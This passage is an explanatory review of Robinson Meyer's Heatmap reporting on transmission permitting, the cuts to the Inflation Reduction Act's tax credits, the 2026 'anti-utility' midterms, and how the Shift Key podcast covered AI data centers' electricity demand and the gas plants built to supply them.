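Meyer concluded that developers should bargain early and in good faith, and that environmental laws guarantee a process but not environmental protection. The contrast between the two states only partly supports him. New Mexico had a better route available and a senator, Martin Heinrich, who pushed the parties to negotiate. In Arizona, good faith might not have been enough, because one alternative ran past poor, mostly Latino neighborhoods in Tucson and another crossed land where the Tohono O'odham Nation had refused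 permission.

SunZia was going fully online in June 2026, and Meyer's article had given 2026 as the year. The Senate Energy Committee's *After Nearly Two Decades of Heinrich’s Advocacy, SunZia Transmission Project* puts its capacity at up to 3,650 megawatts, less than the 4,500 in his article. Meyer had written that at full power the line would meet about 1% of the country's electricity needs, so the country would have to repeat the effort 99 times. But wind farms usually average less than half their maximum output, so SunZia's real share is probably below half a percent, which strengthens his case for faster permits.

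#### The repeal of the climate law's tax credits

Emily Pontecorvo, not Meyer, wrote Heatmap's analysis of the House Republicans' plan to cut the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits. She wrote on May 12, 2025 that the plan appeared to amount to "a back-door full repeal". Evergreen Collaborative, a group that supports the credits, reproduces her main points in *GOP Tax Proposal a “Back-Door Repeal” of Climate Law* (2025).

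She pointed out that the plan would shrink the credits for clean power from 2029 and end them for new projects in 2032. The phase-out was stricter than those dates suggest, because a project would have to be running by the deadline, whereas existing law only required it to have started construction. A developer facing years of permit fights could not be sure of qualifying, and lenders would know that. The plan also ended developers' right to sell their credits to other companies, which many of them relied on to raise money.

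The bill grew harsher before the House passed it, according to the research firm Rhodium Group, and the House version also included a $250 yearly fee on electric vehicles. The law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 dropped the fee and let developers keep selling their credits. Wind and solar projects had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027, while nuclear, geothermal and battery projects could still qualify for full credits into the 2030s. Credits for buying electric cars ended in September 2025. "Full repeal" was nearly accurate for wind, solar and electric cars, but it overstated the cuts to the other credits.

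#### "The Anti-Utility Election"

Two days after the Democrats' large victory in the November 2026 midterms, Meyer argued in Heatmap's *The Anti-Utility Election* (2026) that electric utilities were among the biggest losers. He noticed that candidates were making unusually specific proposals about utilities. Adam Hamilton, the newly elected Democratic senator from Kansas, wanted companies to bid to build power lines instead of leaving the work to the local utility. Utilities generally earn a regulated profit on what they build, so they lose that profit when another company gets the job.

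Investors seemed unworried. The S&P 500 fell almost 4.4% that day, but an index of utility shares fell less than 1%, and two of the largest utilities, Duke and Southern, gained. Meyer found this surprising. It is only weak evidence against him, though, because investors often move into utilities when the market falls, reasoning that people still pay their electric bills in bad times.

Other results fit his argument. Krugman (2026), in *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions*, reported that Democrats won some races for utility regulator in Republican states after outside groups spent millions of dollars. These races are more direct evidence than a Senate candidate's platform, since regulators decide what utilities may charge. Pomerantz (2026), in *These governors won the ratepayer revolt election. They ran on utility accountability*, found that winning candidates for governor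 had made similar promises. But Pomerantz, who runs a utility watchdog group, admitted his bias and said he was not claiming that electricity prices had won the election for the Democrats.

Heatmap's own data reporting comes closer to making that claim. In October, *The Battleground Districts Where Electricity Bills Have Surged the Most* (2026) reported that September bills in competitive Republican-held districts had risen by a median of 21% in two years. After the vote, *Where Rising Electricity Prices Showed Up in the Blue Wave* (2026) reported that congressional seats were more likely to change parties in states where bills had risen fastest. Those states differed in many other ways, so the pattern cannot show that bills changed the result. Meyer's claim about utilities does not depend on that, because a governor or regulator who promised to hold down rates can hurt a utility's profits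 regardless of why voters chose them.

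## How has Shift Key changed since 2024, and what has Meyer said on it about AI's electricity demand?

Shift Key began in early 2024 as a weekly conversation about decarbonization between Meyer and Jesse Jenkins, a Princeton professor who builds computer models of energy systems. By late 2026 Meyer was the only regular host, after AI's demand for power led to Jenkins's departure as co-host. Since its first months, the show has discussed how much electricity AI will need. After an interview in April 2024, Meyer thought there were good reasons to doubt that it would need very much, but he has since changed his mind.

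### A reporter and a modeler

Most early episodes explained one part of the energy system, often with a guest. Heatmap's notes for *A Skeptic's Take on AI and Energy Growth*, a first-season interview, also list many of the second season's episodes. That season began in August 2024 with Wally Adeyemo, then the Treasury's second-ranking official, discussing the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits. Later episodes covered new ways of drilling for geothermal energy, $27 billion in federal money for green banks, and the interconnection queue, where wind and solar farms can wait more than a decade for permission to connect to the grid. Each host usually also shared a piece of good news, called an "upshift", or bad news, called a "downshift".

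Before the 2024 election, Jenkins and his guest Sonia Aggarwal, who ran the think tank Energy Innovation, discussed what voters could and could not learn from their models about how each outcome would affect emissions. The episode's reading list included the annual report of the REPEAT Project, Jenkins's own modeling effort. Other episodes had no guest. In Heatmap's *Spain's Blackout and the Miracle of the Modern Power Grid*, the two hosts discussed what may have caused the Iberian blackout and how grid operators keep voltage and frequency steady.

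Heatmap's *The Power Grid Just Passed Its Biggest Test in Years* (2026), their episode of February 13, is a good example of how they divided the work. The Northeast had just had three weeks of freezing weather. Meyer opened by noting that oil had generated 40% of New England's electricity at the peak of the storm, when it normally generates almost none. He said this mattered beyond that storm because New England's heaviest demand will move from summer to winter as homes switch to electric heat and new data centers and factories open. He had also driven past snow-covered solar panels in his hometown. He guessed that they might still be producing 10% of their usual power, but Jenkins doubted even that.

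Jenkins said that grid planners would eventually "derate" solar to almost zero in winter, and Meyer stopped him to ask what the word meant. The question led Jenkins to explain the most useful idea in the episode to listeners who didn't already know it. A grid operator cannot count on every power plant when demand peaks, he said, because gas plants freeze or lose their fuel to home heating, the wind drops, and batteries run down. The operator therefore credits each plant with only part of its capacity. To be sure of meeting 100 megawatts of peak demand, it might need 180 or 250 megawatts of plants.

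### Jenkins leaves to supply data centers

At the start of the same episode, Jenkins announced that he was stepping back to become an occasional guest host. He had co-founded Firma Power, a startup that aims to supply data centers with clean, reliable electricity by getting more capacity out of wind, solar and storage projects. He thought people often overlook these projects as a way to serve such large customers. Meyer remarked that when they started talking about AI's electricity surge, they had not known it would take Jenkins away from the show. Jenkins may already have been appearing less often, since the hosts wished each other a happy new year in mid-February and joked that it felt like October 2025 again.

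The change also made the show's coverage of data centers less awkward, because a person who sells power to data centers has a financial interest in whether listeners believe the demand is real and that clean energy can meet it. Jenkins still has that interest when he returns as a guest host, so he or Meyer will need to mention it whenever the subject comes up.

Meyer promised a "newsier" show with a changing set of occasional co-hosts, and episodes did become more frequent. The February 13 episode was the 27th of the third season and the September 2 episode was the 66th, or about four episodes every three weeks. Heatmap then switched to a single running count, which reached 164 at the end of November.

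Meyer now appears with a co-host less often. Heatmap's episode list, *Shift Key with Robinson Meyer*, names no other host for any of the nine episodes from 156 to 164, though two Heatmap colleagues joined him for a live recording at a Yale conference three days after the midterms. Four of the nine were mainly about the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill that would change how the federal government issues permits. Meyer interviewed leaders of Evergreen Action, one of the few environmental groups to endorse the bill, and later the president of Earthjustice, which opposed it. He told listeners that talking only to supporters would not be enough. Inviting opponents replaces some of the argument that a second host used to provide, but it does not provide an energy modeler to question a guest's numbers.

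In episode 164, Meyer interviewed Dan Stein, who runs Giving Green, a nonprofit that recommends climate charities and was also a sponsor of the show. Meyer disclosed the sponsorship before the interview. He added that the episode was not part of it, and that Giving Green had no control over the questions and no say in the final edit.

This was a good disclosure because it came first and was specific about what the sponsor could not do. Meyer had also interviewed Stein around the same time of year in earlier years, which makes it less likely that Stein was invited because of the sponsorship. Listeners still have to judge whether Meyer went easy on an organization that had sponsored the previous eight episodes. The interview's notes also included Giving Green's appeal for donations.

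ON.energy, which sells battery systems to AI data centers, sponsored a November 23 episode about data centers. It had a stake in the subject, though it didn't supply the guest. The show's notes list it among the sponsors, as they would for any other episode.

### Koomey's doubts

That November episode looked back to one from the show's first months, an interview with Jonathan Koomey, an independent researcher who studies computing's energy use. The interview took place on April 3, 2024, according to Koomey's *I appeared on the Shift Key Podcast on April 3, 2024*, and focused on forecasts of electricity demand. Utilities and technology companies were warning that AI would overwhelm the electricity markets, and the hosts asked whether that was true or "a sales pitch meant to build more gas plants". Utilities profit from building, so they benefit from high forecasts.

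Koomey argued that AI might not break the electricity system, and he placed the new alarm within a long history of anxiety about computing's energy use. The episode's reading list included a review of past forecasts of electricity demand. If forecasters have raised false alarms before, a new one needs better evidence than a utility's chart showing rising demand.

Meyer later recalled that when the show began covering data centers, nobody knew whether the predicted growth in demand would arrive, partly because Nvidia was announcing a chip that would use 90% or even 99% less electricity.

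### From whether to how

Within a year, the hosts had largely stopped asking whether the demand was real. In Heatmap's *What's Really Holding Back New Data Centers*, released on March 26, 2025, they interviewed Peter Freed, Meta's director of energy strategy from 2014 to 2024. The episode notes compared the electricity that technology companies were trying to buy with the consumption of large cities. The hosts asked what was limiting construction, whether the companies were running short of gas, and whether AI might accidentally bring back coal.

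Freed thought that much of the apparent demand was speculative. Meyer later recalled him saying that "two guys in a pickup truck" could announce that they were data center developers, and everyone would add their project to the total. This supports Koomey's distrust of forecasts, though Freed had no doubt that the boom was real. He was also confident that the power industry could meet the demand, although gas turbines were scarce.

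The show covered worries about power prices in August 2025 and the risk of an AI bubble later that year. Freed returned for a conversation that Heatmap released on February 25, 2026. Meyer introduced it by saying that AI was the biggest story in the American economy and that "nobody knows what's going on with it". He put that year's investment in data centers at $600 billion to $700 billion.

Freed now estimated that perhaps 10% of the data centers proposed around the country would become complete campuses. Inexperienced developers were getting stuck on permits, local opposition and financing. He was hearing that the projects that did go ahead faced shortages of skilled electricians and of equipment such as transformers and circuit breakers. He had never thought electricity generation would be the main bottleneck.

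Meyer asked him about the Jevons paradox, which Jenkins had explained in the first interview. When something becomes cheaper and needs less energy, people may use so much more of it that total energy use rises. A chip that needs 90% less electricity per task lowers the total only if people run fewer than ten times as many tasks. Freed said the paradox was holding for AI. Meyer made the same point from his own coverage, noting that the efficient chips had gone into use and demand was still growing.

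### Gas, batteries and what the statistics miss

The biggest change Freed described was that developers were building gas plants on their own sites, because a grid connection could take five or seven years. In the projects he knew, those plants were big enough to run the entire data center. Almost all the developers planned to connect to the grid eventually. They might then truck the generators to another site, keep them as backup, or let the local utility call on them when demand was high.

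They were pairing the gas with batteries, because data centers can tolerate very little downtime. A power supply that works 99% of the time is down for more than three and a half days a year, while one that works 99.999% of the time, one of the standards Freed mentioned, is down for about five minutes. Lithium-ion batteries that last two or four hours help to provide that extra reliability. Meyer pointed out that people who work on climate usually think of pairing batteries with solar power. Freed said that most developers of these gas projects saw adding renewables as one more complication, although Google had bought Intersect Power, a company formed to build campuses with solar, storage and some gas.

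Meyer then said that renewables accounted for 90% to 95% of the new capacity joining the grid, but that a data center with its own gas plant might not appear in grid statistics at all. Its demand would show up first in the gas system. He also warned that renewables do especially well in capacity figures, which measure the most a plant can produce rather than what it does produce. Freed agreed that nobody was reporting the output of fully private plants. Meyer's point about these plants was his most useful contribution to the interview, because it means the grid can look cleaner every year while a growing number of gas plants operate outside any utility's plans. The lack of reporting also makes it hard to tell how many there are.

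Meyer said the gas boom started when Elon Musk's company xAI showed that turbines were still available "if you didn't care about the pollution". Until then, many people had thought that only renewables could be built quickly enough for data centers. He also mentioned a new poll by Heatmap Pro, that day's sponsor, which found that more than half of respondents would oppose a data center in their community. He partly blamed AI executives who describe their own technology as a danger. Freed thought that opposition to data centers mostly reflected the public's dislike of AI, and that the pollution would make it worse.

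In May 2026, Shift Key aired Nvidia's case that AI will cut emissions. That summer's news suggested that AI would raise them, at least in the short run. On September 2, Meyer told listeners that the country was seeing "a new kind of natural gas build out", according to Heatmap's *Transcript* (2026) of the episode. In mid-August, the research firm Cleanview had identified Amazon as the company behind Gigawatt Ranch, a planned 7.6-gigawatt gas plant in Texas. Meyer said that it would be the largest power plant of any kind in the United States, about half a gigawatt bigger than the Grand Coulee Dam. News of a 9.2-gigawatt project by OpenAI and Nvidia came a week later.

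If the Amazon plant ran at full power all year, it would generate about 67 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours), nearly as much as the increase in the world's data center consumption in 2025. Both projects were still plans, and Freed expected most planned data centers to fail. His estimate is less reassuring for these projects than for an unknown developer's, because these companies have far more money and know how much computing they need.

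### Meyer looks back

On November 23, Meyer returned to the Koomey interview in Heatmap's *How AI Ate the American Economy* (2026). He recalled concluding from it that there were "very rational reasons to be skeptical" that AI would soon become a major new source of energy demand, but said AI and its energy use had since "exploded onto the American economy". His guest was Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator who hosts another Heatmap podcast, Load Bearing. She had spent months asking officials, utility executives, developers and activists whether data centers can be developed responsibly.

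As evidence, Meyer cited the World Energy Outlook, the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which had come out the week before. He said it predicted that computing's energy demand would double worldwide by 2030 and that AI data centers would drive 75% of the increase.

The doubling matches the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which projects that data centers' electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The 75% figure is plausible, but it depends on how much electricity AI-focused data centers used in 2025. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that their consumption will triple by 2030. Three-quarters of the total increase is about 350 TWh, so for both figures to be right, those centers must have used about 175 TWh in 2025, or more than a third of all data center electricity.

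"Predicts" is also a little strong. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, a guide to the report for the website Carbon Brief, explains that the report sets out several possible futures, each with different assumptions about government policy. Meyer also used a worldwide forecast to support a claim about the American economy, though his own show had already discussed American evidence. In the February 13 episode, Heatmap's hosts talked about PJM, the country's largest electricity market, which runs from the mid-Atlantic to the Great Lakes. They expected its peak demand to reach about 160 gigawatts that summer, breaking a record set 20 years earlier, though that figure covers all electricity use, not only data centers.

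### Which of the doubts survived

The doubt that Meyer remembers best has proved wrong. Data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, while the world's total electricity use grew by 3%. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew even faster. AI did become more efficient, as some people expected, and the IEA says the energy needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. But demand has still grown because more people use AI, and they increasingly use it for heavier work, such as running AI agents.

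The suspicion about a sales pitch was partly right, because utilities had an interest in high forecasts and many of the proposed data centers will probably never be built. But enough of the demand was real to set off the gas boom the hosts had worried about.

Koomey's caution about forecasts still makes sense. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows that the agency's outlook for 2030 has barely changed since 2025 despite the surge in investment, because shortages of equipment such as gas turbines, transformers and computer memory are holding back construction. Its projection works out to growth of about 14% a year, which is slower than the growth in 2025, so extending the latest growth rate would have produced a higher forecast.

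Koomey's narrower claim, that AI might not break the electricity system, has also held up so far. The IEA expects data centers to account for only about 3% of global electricity demand in 2030. Jenkins said that even during the long freeze of early 2026, the blackouts came from damaged power lines, not a shortage of generation. Meyer's recollection of the interview makes Koomey look more mistaken than he was, because AI can become a major new source of demand without bringing down the grid.

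But data centers have spared the grid some of the strain by building their own gas plants, which add to emissions whether or not they are connected to it. The grid's ability to cope in this way does little to answer the question that opened the 2024 episode, which was whether AI would "break the climate system".
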